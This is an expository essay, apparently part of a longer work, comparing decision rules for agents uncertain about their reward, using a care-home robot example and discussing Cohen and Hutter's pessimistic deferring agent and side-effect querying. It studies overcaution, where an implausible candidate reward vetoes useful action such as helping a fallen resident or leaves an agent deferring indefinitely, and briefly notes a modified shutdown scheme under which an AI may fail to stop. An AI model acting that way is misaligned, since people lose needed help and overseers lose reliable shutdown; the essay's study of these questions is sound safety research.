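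Caps can't help when plausible candidates block one another. If the candidates for Ada, Ben and Cleo are equally plausible, every timetable's average gain is 0. All of these credal sets contain the plausibilities, so no timetable's worst-case average gain is above 0, and the agent has no reason to leave the baseline.

Splitting a hypothesis into near-copies doesn't affect either rule, because the cap on the copies' combined weight is the same as the cap on the original. But as evidence against a candidate builds up, its cap shrinks towards 0 under the tail average, while under ε-contamination it never falls below ε. With ε = 0.1, a one-in-a-million candidate that scored Help at −100 would take about 10 off Help's score under ε-contamination and block Help.

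### Mixing a best guess with the worst case

The ε-contaminated score is the same as (1 − ε) times the weighted average plus ε times the minimum. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, apply a similar mix to language models:

$$\lambda\, J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\,\min_i J_i(\pi)$$

Here *J* is a policy's expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and the nominal reward is the reward model that the designers trust most. Yan and colleagues took the idea from a 2006 paper by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor. They avoid the pure minimum because it often gives mediocre results in every situation and depends on modelling the set of candidates precisely, which is difficult for language models.

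Their reward model has five output heads on a shared network. Each head estimates the mean and standard deviation of a response's reward, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with λ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then tested it on benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and other skills. After 200 training steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher at λ = 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 1.40% higher at λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the improvements were 2.42% and 2.03%. With the nominal reward alone, the model got worse at some tasks during the last 600 steps.

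Some of this stability may come from learning less. Yan and colleagues note that a reward which is the same for every response gives the model nothing to learn from, and that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. When they trained models on random rewards for 200 steps, performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the minimum of several and least with a constant reward. They see this as an advantage of the minimum, since the original model was already good. A robot whose baseline is to wait would lose more by staying close to that baseline.

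Because the nominal reward is a single candidate, the adversary can give any other candidate a weight of 1 − λ, however implausible it is. Suppose the set includes the exact inverse of the nominal reward. A policy that gains *g* under the nominal reward then scores at most

$$\lambda g - (1-\lambda)g = (2\lambda-1)\,g$$

so the agent has no reason to act unless λ is above one half. A setting of 0.6 would pass this test and 0.4 would fail. The earlier proposal to add ε times a favoured utility function to the minimum amounts to a mix with λ = ε/(1 + ε), so the same limit applies.

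The choice of nominal reward also affects which action the robot picks. With λ = 0.6 and R1 as the nominal reward, Help scores 2 and Tidy 0.8. With R2 as the nominal reward, Stage scores 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × (−6) = 4.8 and Help 1.4, so the robot stages cheerful scenes. A reward model can be confident and wrong, as the video reading might be. Using the weighted average as the nominal reward is safer here, because Help then scores 1.65 and Stage −0.82. Even if we swap the plausibilities of R1 and R2, Help still beats Stage by 1.52 to 1.16, although maximising the average alone would select Stage.

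### The soft minimum

Instead of setting a cap in advance, designers can let the adversary choose any distribution but charge for moving away from the plausibilities. The usual charge is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when *q* equals the plausibilities *w* and grows as they diverge. With β as the price per unit, a policy's score is

$$S_\beta(\pi) = \min_q\left[\sum_i q_i\,G_i(\pi) + \beta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{w_i}\right]$$

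The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this formula in 2001. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes it as suiting a decision maker who has a best guess about the true probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. A higher β means more trust in that guess.

We can solve for the adversary's choice by defining

$$Z=\sum_i w_i\,e^{-G_i(\pi)/\beta},\qquad q_i^*=\frac{w_i\,e^{-G_i(\pi)/\beta}}{Z}$$

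The second definition lets us write each gain as −β log(*q*ᵢ\*/*w*ᵢ) − β log *Z*. If we substitute this into the score, the terms in *w* cancel and the quantity in brackets becomes

$$\beta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{q_i^*}\;-\;\beta\log Z$$

The first term is β times the relative entropy between *q* and *q*\*. It is never negative and equals 0 when *q* = *q*\*, so the minimum is

$$S_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{-G_i(\pi)/\beta}$$

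This is the entropic soft minimum. The adversary multiplies each candidate's plausibility by a factor that grows exponentially as the policy's gain under that candidate falls. The score approaches the weighted average as β rises and the plain minimum as β falls towards 0.

| Policy | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 5, with R3 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Help | −0.09 | 5.04 | −20.5 |
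| Stage | −3.00 | −0.89 | −40.4 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises R3's weight in Help's score from 0.02 to more than 0.99, and the robot tidies. Help scores higher than Tidy once β passes about 1.3. At β = 5, R3's weight is 0.12, and the robot helps. But if R3 is ten times as large, its weight is above 0.99 even at β = 5.

One clear advantage of the soft minimum over the plain minimum is that a candidate that gives two policies the same score has no effect on the choice between them. For a given β, the policy with the highest soft minimum is the one with the lowest sum Σ*w*ᵢe^(−*G*ᵢ/β), and such a candidate adds the same amount to both policies' sums. If R3 scored both Tidy and Help at −4, the maxmin rule would rank them equally, while the soft minimum would prefer Help. Strzalecki proves that this property, a form of the economist Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, is what separates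 Hansen and Sargent's rule from a much wider class.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, had described that wider class:

$$V(f)=\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p)\right\}$$

The cost function *c* can take many forms. If it is 0 for distributions in a set and infinite for all others, the formula becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If it is β times relative entropy, the formula is the soft minimum. To allow this variety, Maccheroni and colleagues weaken Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. Under the weaker axiom, mixing two acts with a constant outcome can change which act is preferred, but replacing that constant with another in the same proportion cannot.

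In the care home, adding the same amount to every gain therefore does not change the ranking, but multiplying every gain by the same factor may. Multiplying all three candidate rewards by five has the same effect as dividing β by five, so a robot with β = 5 would switch from helping to tidying. Such rescaling does not change the ranking under the maxmin rule or a tail average. Designers who use the soft minimum have to choose β and the size of the rewards together.

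Hansen and Sargent also proposed a version with a fixed limit η on relative entropy instead of a penalty. The 2016 slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* explain that the limit gives the same set of models for every plan, which makes it a credal set that caps each candidate's weight. A limit of η = 0.3 allows R3 a weight of at most about 0.20 and a one-in-a-million candidate at most about 0.03. Strzalecki notes that applied work uses the penalty version because it is mathematically easier.

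### How much loss a low plausibility can offset

The collapse in Help's score follows from a general bound. Every term in *Z* is positive, so *Z* is at least as large as the term for any single candidate *i*. Taking −β log of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$S_\beta(\pi)\ \le\ -\beta\log\left(w_i\,e^{-G_i(\pi)/\beta}\right) = G_i(\pi) + \beta\log\frac{1}{w_i}$$

A policy's score is therefore at most its gain under candidate *i* plus β log(1/*w*ᵢ), for every *i*. R3 has weight 0.02, and log(1/0.02) is 3.9. Help's gain under R3 is −40, so with β = 5 the bound is −40 + 19.6 = −20.4, just above Help's actual score of −20.5.

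The allowance grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of a candidate's plausibility. At β = 1, a candidate with a plausibility of one in a million gets an allowance of 13.8, so it can still block any policy that loses more than 13.8 under that candidate. Under a simplicity prior with the same β, each extra bit in a candidate's description adds only 0.69 to the allowance.

Suppose a policy gains 5 under every candidate except one. For each rule, the table shows the largest loss the policy can have under that one candidate without scoring worse than the baseline.

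| Rule | Remaining candidate at 2% | Remaining candidate at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| Soft minimum, β = 5 | 17 | 67 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 37 | 45 |
| Relative entropy at most 0.3 | 20 | 150 |
| Tail average, α = 0.1 | 20 | 500,000 |
| Weighted average | 245 | 5 million |

When a candidate has a weight of 2%, several of these rules are about equally cautious. At one in a million, a robot using the tail average accepts a loss more than 7,000 times as large as a robot using the soft minimum with β = 5 would. The soft minimum makes the robot more likely to act on a far-fetched warning that turns out to be right, but also more likely to be stopped by a far-fetched inverse.

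If rewards have no limit, a candidate of any plausibability above 0 can block a policy under all of these rules, including the average. The soft minimum needs an especially tight limit. If no candidate can score a policy below −100 and β = 5, an inverted candidate could block a policy that gains 5 under all the others unless the candidate's plausibility was below about one in 770 million. A simplicity prior would assign a plausibility that low only if the candidate took about 30 more bits to describe than the intended reward.

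In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent describe the underlying choice as how much weight to give best guesses versus feared outcomes. They warn that considering only feared outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do badly in normal conditions. They also reject the idea that admitting uncertainty should always favour inaction. Strzalecki shows that an observer can work out the penalty a person places on relative entropy from that person's choices, so designers could set β by asking people which losses in a table like this one they would accept.

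### Variance penalties

A common shortcut in language-model training is to subtract a multiple of the variance of the candidates' scores from their average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how this relates to the soft minimum. They treat a response's reward *r* as a probability distribution rather than a single number, and derive the score −β log 𝔼[e^(−*r*/β)] from an adversary who pays for relative entropy. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested on ensembles then turn out to be special cases. The average is the limit for large β, the minimum is the limit for small β, and the variance penalty is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution:

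$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] = \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance. For other distributions the penalty is only an approximation, and the penalised score can fall below every candidate's score. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score and two a low one. As β falls, the soft minimum approaches the lowest of the ten scores, but the variance-penalised score keeps falling, to values lower than any weighted average of the ten scores could be.

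In the care home example, the penalised score can be too low or too high. Help's gains have a mean of 5.42 and a variance of 2.04. At β = 0.1, the penalised score is −4.80, which is lower than R3's −4. At β = 1, it is 4.40, far above the soft minimum of −0.09, because a single unlikely loss adds little to the variance.

A variance penalty can cause paralysis even when no policy has a negative gain under any candidate. Suppose a policy gains 1 under candidates with 98% of the plausibility and 100 under the rest. Its mean is 2.98 and its variance is 192, so at β = 5 it scores −16.2, and the agent prefers to wait. The soft minimum can't cause paralysis in such cases, because it never falls below the lowest gain.

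Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, and finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula is also sensitive to a single low score when β is small. For distributions with extreme tails, they suggest a tail average instead. In the care home, a tail average would soften R3's effect without removing it. Raising Help's loss under R3 from 4 to 40 lowers its soft minimum at β = 5 by 25.5, but its tail average at α = 0.1 by only 7.2.

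The paper also derives a formula with the signs reversed, β log 𝔼[e^(*r*/β)], by treating a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty with Bayes' rule. This score is never below the mean, so uncertainty makes an option look better. At β = 1, Help would score 5.70 and Stage 11.03. Uncertainty about rewards therefore makes an agent cautious only if its designers also choose a cautious way to combine the candidate rewards.

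### Confidence functions

The soft minimum adds a charge for implausible distributions. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, divide instead. They give each distribution *p* a confidence φ(*p*) between 0 and 1, discard those below a threshold φ₀, and value an act *f* at

$$J(f)=\min_{p:\ \varphi(p)\ge\varphi_0}\ \frac{1}{\varphi(p)}\int u(f)\,dp$$

Chateauneuf and Faro's rule divides the expected utility under each distribution by the confidence in that distribution, then takes the minimum. Dividing by a low confidence raises the result, so that distribution is less likely to set the minimum. In one of their examples, confidence about Ellsberg's urn B is 1 for an even mixture of colours and declines to 0 for urns of a single colour. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the most pessimistic mixture left has a 14.6% chance of the winning colour. The maxmin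 rule over the remaining mixtures would value the $100 bet at $14.60. Chateauneuf and Faro's rule divides that by the mixture's confidence of 0.5 and values the bet at $29.30.

The formula requires non-negative utilities, with the worst possible consequence at 0. Gains over a baseline can be negative, and dividing a loss by a low confidence makes it larger. Suppose each candidate's confidence is its plausibility divided by that of R1, so that R3's confidence is 1/30. Help's loss of 4 under R3 would then become 120, and the least trusted candidate would have the most power to block an action.

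Chateauneuf and Faro suggest, as future work, multiplying losses by the confidence while still dividing gains by it. Help would then score −0.13 under R3. This is still below 0, so the robot would tidy unless the threshold removed R3.

Moving the zero point works better. The lowest gain in the original example is −6, so we can add 6 to every gain. Help's scores become 12, 11 and 2, and dividing them by confidences of 1, 0.63 and 1/30 gives 12, 17.4 and 60. If we take the minimum over the three candidates alone, Help scores 12 and Tidy 7, so the robot helps. However, if Help had been the worst possible outcome under R3, its shifted score there would have been 0. Dividing 0 by any confidence gives 0, so R3 would still have blocked Help at any plausibility that passed the threshold.

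### Adding logarithms

Armstrong's tentative suggestion, log(*R*₁) + log(*R*₂), has the same weakness at 0. Maximising this sum is equivalent to maximising the product of the two rewards. If one reward is for happy people and the other is for videos of them, Armstrong expects the agent to produce many videos but also many happy people.

The sum of logarithms removes one problem with units, because the candidates don't need to be normalised first. If Ben's candidate gives 0.1 per hour instead of 1, the logarithm of its reward falls by the same amount for every timetable, so the robot still divides its ten hours equally between Ada and Ben. Under the maxmin rule, Ben would get 9.1 of those hours.

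But the sum does depend on where each candidate's zero is, because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches 0, and negative numbers have no logarithm. If we set each candidate's zero at its lowest-scoring policy, Help scores 9, 5 and 2 under the three candidates and Tidy scores 4, 1 and 6.5. The products are 90 and 26, so the robot helps. If Help scored below 0.58 under R3 instead of 2, Tidy would have the larger product, and R3 would again block Help even though Help would still score far higher under R1 and R2.

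Multiplying each logarithm by the candidate's plausibility makes this veto much weaker. If the agent can't randomise, R3 would block Help only if Help's score under R3 were below about 10⁻²³. But this result again depends on the zero point. If the designers use waiting as the zero and allow lotteries, every acceptable policy must gain something under R3. The best lottery then helps residents only about 10% of the time and tidies the rest of the time, even though R3 has only 2% of the plausibility.

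## Deferring or asking when every useful action is vetoed

One candidate reward may block every useful action, whichever way the agent combines its candidates. The agent could then hand the decision to a person, or ask a question whose answer removes the veto. Both options require someone who is available and knows more than the agent does.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case and sometimes defers to a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers trust. The agent's candidate models are world-models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will receive, given everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent updates each model's plausibility by Bayes' rule.

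At each step, the agent takes the β-mass set of its most plausible models, written ℳ, and finds the policy with the highest worst case over that set:

$$Y = \max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\ V_\nu(\pi)$$

Here *V*ᵥ(π) is the discounted reward that the policy would collect from now on if model ν were right, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call *Y* the pessimistic value.

The agent then decides whether to follow this policy or defer. It has a second set of models, which predict what the mentor would do, and it updates these whenever the mentor acts. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their plausibility, and works out the value *X* of the mentor's behaviour if both are right. It also draws a random positive number *Z*. The agent defers if

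$$X > Y + Z \qquad\text{or}\qquad Y = 0$$

The second test, the zero condition, makes the agent defer when each policy would earn zero reward under at least one model in the set. Zero here means the lowest possible reward, whereas a gain of zero in the care home means doing as well as the baseline.

The first test deals with milder paralysis, such as when the care-home robot tidies instead of helping. Suppose the gains in the original example are rescaled so that −6 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1, and the robot is sure that a nurse would help the residents. Tidy then has a pessimistic value of 0.36, while the nurse's behaviour is worth 0.67 under R1 and 0.61 under R2. If *Z* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the robot defers about 14% of the time and tidies otherwise.

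Deferring also produces evidence, because the robot sees the reward that follows when the nurse helps someone. R3 predicted a low reward, so it becomes less plausible if the reward is high. Once R3 drops out of the set, the robot can help without the nurse. This works only because the robot observes its reward. If it had to infer the reward from the nurse's behaviour, a reversed reward with a reversed planner would explain that behaviour equally well.

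### How an extreme hypothesis keeps the agent safe

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, meaning one that has never happened in the agent's history. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. But a program must be able to check whether the event has happened, within limits on time and memory that the designers set when they choose the agent's models.

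Suppose the event *E* is the robot unlocking the medicine cupboard, and let μ be the true world-model. The proof uses a second model, μ_E, which matches μ until the robot unlocks the cupboard, then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for the event, so μ_E is among the agent's models. Let *c* be the prior of μ_E divided by the prior of μ. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so the ratio of their plausibilities stays at *c*.

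The plausibility of μ can fall by chance, but probably not very far. By the share-price argument that Bengio and colleagues also used, the probability that it ever falls to (1 − β)/*c* or below is at most (1 − β)/(*c w*(μ)), where *w*(μ) is the prior of μ. While the plausibility of μ stays above that level, μ_E has more than 1 − β of the total plausibility. The other models then have less than β in total, so the set must include μ_E.

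Any policy that starts by unlocking the cupboard now has a worst case of 0. If another policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If no policy does, the zero condition hands the decision to the mentor. Therefore

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}$$

The safety comes entirely from a veto by an extreme hypothesis that no evidence has refuted. μ_E is the same kind of candidate as R4, which reversed when the care home opened a new wing. Pruning candidates that reverse like this, as Armstrong advises, would also remove the protection.

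The guarantee also requires far more pessimism than the thresholds in earlier examples did. Suppose that μ has a prior of 0.1 and that describing the event takes ten extra bits, so *c* is 1/1,024. For a 95% guarantee, β must be at least 0.999995. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model is already plausible when the agent takes over. If the true model's plausibility had reached 0.9 by then, a β of 0.99996 would be enough for the same guarantee.

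The same mechanism blocks good events. The agent has a model like μ_E for every event that is simple enough to check, so it would also leave Lavaland's pot of gold alone until the mentor had picked one up. If the mentor does something new and rewards continue, this refutes the corresponding model and ends its veto, so the mentor's behaviour gradually extends what the agent may do. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this within the limits.

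The theorem covers actions that bring about the event immediately. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen points out that "taking an action that eventually causes *E*" is itself an event, so the theorem can cover that too. But that event may be much harder to check, which could put it outside the limits.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, even for an agent this cautious, the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches 0. They also prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's.

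The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's behaviour kept looking clearly better than the agent's own policy. The agent would keep deferring and observing the results. Models that predicted these results badly would lose plausibility, until the remaining models roughly agreed on the value of the mentor's behaviour. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it would do at least that well by itself, and the mentor would no longer look clearly better.

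Sometimes the agent does better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin and earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, an average of 0.75. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that they expect something similar in complex environments, because people often miss patterns that a 99% pessimistic agent would be confident enough to use. Doing better than the mentor matters because an agent that merely imitated the mentor could also match the mentor's results.

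These results have serious limits. The true world-model has to be among the agent's models. The designers must also keep every actual reward above some fixed positive minimum, or the zero condition might keep recurring. According to Cohen, breaking this rule would affect only the performance results, not the safety results. Nobody can compute the agent's plausibilities in general, so any real system would need approximations that might not preserve the guarantees. Cohen imagines an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish.

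The theorems also set no limit on how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that no useful limit is possible in a completely general environment, because it may contain traps from which no agent can recover. Cohen writes in his post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that he doesn't know how useful it would be at a level of β that people could trust. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took this to mean that a safe agent might always defer. Strictly, the theorem rules that out, but it would still allow an agent to defer for a thousand years before acting, which would make the agent useless.

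### Acting on an unreliable signal

An agent doesn't always need a mentor to overcome a veto. In an earlier example, a hint that was right 75% of the time gave the care-home robot a reason to act even though its candidates were R1 and its exact inverse. The proposal to use immediate shutdown as a baseline comes with a similar example, in which the agent also has a safe compromise:

| Outcome | Value under the first candidate | Value under the second candidate |
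|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

With no further information, the maxmin rule picks the compromise. Now suppose the agent will receive a signal that points to the correct candidate 75% of the time. If the agent chooses A when the signal points to the first candidate and B when it points to the second, its expected value is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever candidate is right, which is more than the 3 that the compromise guarantees. The agent doesn't need to know how plausible either candidate was beforehand. Any signal that is right more than 60% of the time would beat the compromise.

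However, the agent has to decide before the signal arrives how it will respond to it. If it waits for the signal and then applies the maxmin rule, both candidate rewards are still in the set. A and B each have a worst case of 0, so the agent picks the compromise whatever the signal is.

A β-mass set avoids this by removing a candidate once the evidence against it is strong enough. If both candidates start equally plausible and β is 0.95, three signals in a row for the same candidate remove the other, because the odds are then 27 to 1. With β at 0.999995, it would take twelve.

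Learning from later signals also conflicts with the safety guarantee in the same proposal, which requires the AI to start with all the information people have. If that information already covers everything the signals could reveal about the right candidate, the AI has nothing more to learn from them. The researcher who made the proposal saw no clear way to resolve this without weakening the guarantee.

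### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent can ask instead of waiting for a signal. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study a robot whose user has told it to turn off a switch. Every route to the switch has a side effect, such as dirtying a carpet or moving a box, and the robot doesn't know which side effects the user minds. It must not cause any without permission, so each one is vetoed until the user allows it. The robot could comply by standing still, but it must also reach the switch, so it has to ask until it finds an acceptable route or can report that none exists.

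The order of the questions affects how many the agent has to ask. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet, and each also requires moving a different box. There is a 50% chance that the user allows dirty carpets and, for each box, a 60% chance that the user allows moving it. An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be acceptable and ask first about the side effect the user is most likely to allow, which is moving the box. This takes 2.24 questions on average.

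Asking about the carpet first takes only 1.7 questions on average. If the answer is no, that rules out both routes and the robot can stop. If the answer is yes, which happens half the time, the robot asks about one box and then, in 40% of those cases, about the other. The average is therefore 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

Finding the best order becomes impractical as the number of side effects grows, so Zhang and colleagues look for good approximations. They first list the smallest groups of side effects that would block every route if the user forbade the whole group. Here these are the carpet alone and the two boxes together. The robot has a safe route once the user has allowed at least one side effect in each group. It knows that there is no safe route once the user has forbidden at least one side effect on each route. Their simpler method scores each side effect by how much an answer would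 help with either task:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{allowed})\times\text{share of groups} \;+\; P(\text{forbidden})\times\text{share of routes}$$

Each share is the fraction of the remaining groups or routes that contain that side effect. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the carpet first.

This method can ask more questions than necessary when a safe route is unlikely. If the chance of permission is 90% for the carpet and 10% for each box, the robot still starts with the carpet and asks an average of 2.71 questions. The paper's second method estimates how many questions would remain after each choice, so it starts with the boxes and asks an average of 2.09.

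In tests on a small grid with up to 14 carpets and 200 random layouts per setting, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the two approximations were much faster. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the second method came closest to the number of questions that someone who already knew the user's preferences would need.

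Other researchers have proved a related result for agents that can consult an oracle about what is safe. Under certain technical assumptions, such an agent needs to ask only where it is uncertain to avoid every unsafe action during training, and it can still find a safe policy that is close to the best.

### Choosing a single question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, studies a robot that already has a safe but inefficient route and may interrupt its user only once. The robot can ask about a limited number of side effects in that interruption.

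The maxmin rule doesn't help the robot choose which question to ask. The user might forbid every side effect, and then the robot would keep its old route whatever it had asked. All questions therefore have the same worst case, and if asking carried even a small penalty, a maxmin robot would never ask. The same applies whenever the baseline scores higher than every other policy under some candidate in the set. An exact inverse of R1 is different because Stage gains 3 under it, so a robot that learned the inverse was right would at least know what to do.

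Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret instead. For each question, they find the most the agent could lose by asking it rather than another question, across all possible sets of permissions, and they choose the question for which this loss is smallest. Their algorithm saves time by ignoring side effects that no sensible route would cause and skipping questions that cannot beat one it has already checked.

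They tested it in 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each, and it always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret. A faster method that picked side effects greedily did well when the robot could ask about only a few, but did worse by comparison as the limit rose. In the results grouped by number of relevant carpets, the difference was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The choice of method made little difference if the user was almost certain to say yes or almost certain to say no.

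A badly chosen question wastes the user's time but doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still acts only on permissions it has received. Designers can therefore choose questions using rough approximations, which wouldn't be safe for choosing the final plan.

The agent also needs a rule for acting between questions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares maxmin and minimax regret while an agent is still asking about its reward. Maxmin policies were much quicker to compute, but minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best policy for the true reward. This is consistent with the care home example, where a maxmin robot would tidy until it had heard enough to reject R3.

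Both papers on side effects assume that the user understands each question and answers correctly, and that permission for one side effect reveals nothing about another.

### When waiting causes harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the baseline is acceptable. Bengio has described the idea behind his guardrail as refusing any action that could cause major harm according to some plausible hypothesis. A commenter objected that doing nothing can also cause harm. In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, an AI with this rule would never pull the lever.

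Suppose a resident in the care home has fallen and can't get up. The table gives invented probabilities of serious harm if the robot waits and if it helps.

| Policy | R1 (0.60) | R2 (0.38) | R3 (0.02) | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40% | 40% | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| Help | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 4% |

If the guardrail rejects any action with a probability of harm above 5%, it blocks Help because of R3, and the robot leaves the resident on the floor. If the designers also apply the limit to waiting, it blocks both policies and the robot has nothing left to choose.

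The commenter suggested comparing the world with and without the AI's intervention, but expected that the AI would still favour inaction whenever it was uncertain. The example supports this, because helping lowers the probability of harm by 38 percentage points under R1 and R2 but raises it by 89 points under R3, so R3 still blocks Help in the worst case. Limiting R3's weight works better. With the 10% tail average, which caps that weight at 0.2, the averaged probability of harm falls to 19.6% for Help and stays at 40% for Wait. The robot would help if it compared the two, but a fixed limit of 5% would still block both.

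One reply to the objection is that people could keep such an AI away from emergencies. It would be useless for flying a burning aeroplane, but it could still invent new technology, including safer AI systems. People also tend to judge harm they cause more severely than harm they fail to prevent, and an AI obliged to correct every injustice would be very hard to control.

This seems reasonable for a research assistant, but the care-home robot can't choose when residents fall. The commenter worried about a similar case, in which AI systems are already running much of the world when the problem arises. The person who replied also warned that if an AI is too cautious to be useful, its programmers will probably keep lowering its caution until it starts doing things. The same danger applies to Cohen and Hutter's agent, because its guarantee disappears long before β reaches 0.95.

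Designers could also choose a better baseline than doing nothing. A robot that finds someone on the floor could call a nurse and stay with the person by default, and a self-driving car could slow down and pull over. The baseline's gain is always 0, so no candidate can veto it, and the robot could call for help whatever R3 predicted. But the designers would then have to work out a safe default for every kind of situation, including some they haven't thought of.

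Even shutdown can be a bad default once the agent has started something. A robot that switches itself off halfway through lifting a resident may drop them. If the shutdown proposal is changed to add a favoured utility function, the AI may instead fail to stop. Suppose it lowers some candidates' scores and then learns that the favoured function is wrong. Its best next step may be to raise whichever scores are now lowest. The proposal's author thought this could be quite dangerous.

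### A mentor who is slow, absent or no better informed

Replacing the baseline with a human mentor changes the guarantee from the agent doing at least as well as inaction to it doing about as well as the mentor would have done in charge. The value of the new guarantee therefore depends on how well the mentor would have done.

Delay can erase the benefit of deferring. Help gains 6 and Tidy gains 1 under the intended reward. If the value of helping falls by 10% every minute, waiting for a nurse is better than tidying if the nurse arrives within 17 minutes. If it halves every minute, as it might in a medical emergency, the nurse has to arrive in under three minutes. Cohen and Hutter's deferral rule has no term for delay because they assume the mentor can act at any step the agent asks.

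If nobody answers, the agent needs some other default, and the designers again have to choose a baseline. This is most likely early on, when almost everything the agent could do is unprecedented. A mentor who had to make every decision for months might reasonably stop paying attention, or ask the designers to lower β.

A mentor who knows no more than the agent can also cause the harm that the agent was avoiding. The safety theorem excludes events that the mentor brings about, and the performance theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor, however bad the mentor is. If the nurse doesn't know that a resident has a fractured hip, letting her decide whether to lift him won't prevent the injury. If she then lifts several residents without visible harm, the robot may conclude that lifting is safe.

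Cohen and Hutter see one advantage in having the mentor act instead of approving the agent's plans. People may fail to recognise a complicated plan that ends in disaster, but they are unlikely to carry one out by accident. An agent that asks permission loses this protection, because the user has to judge plans they would never have thought of.
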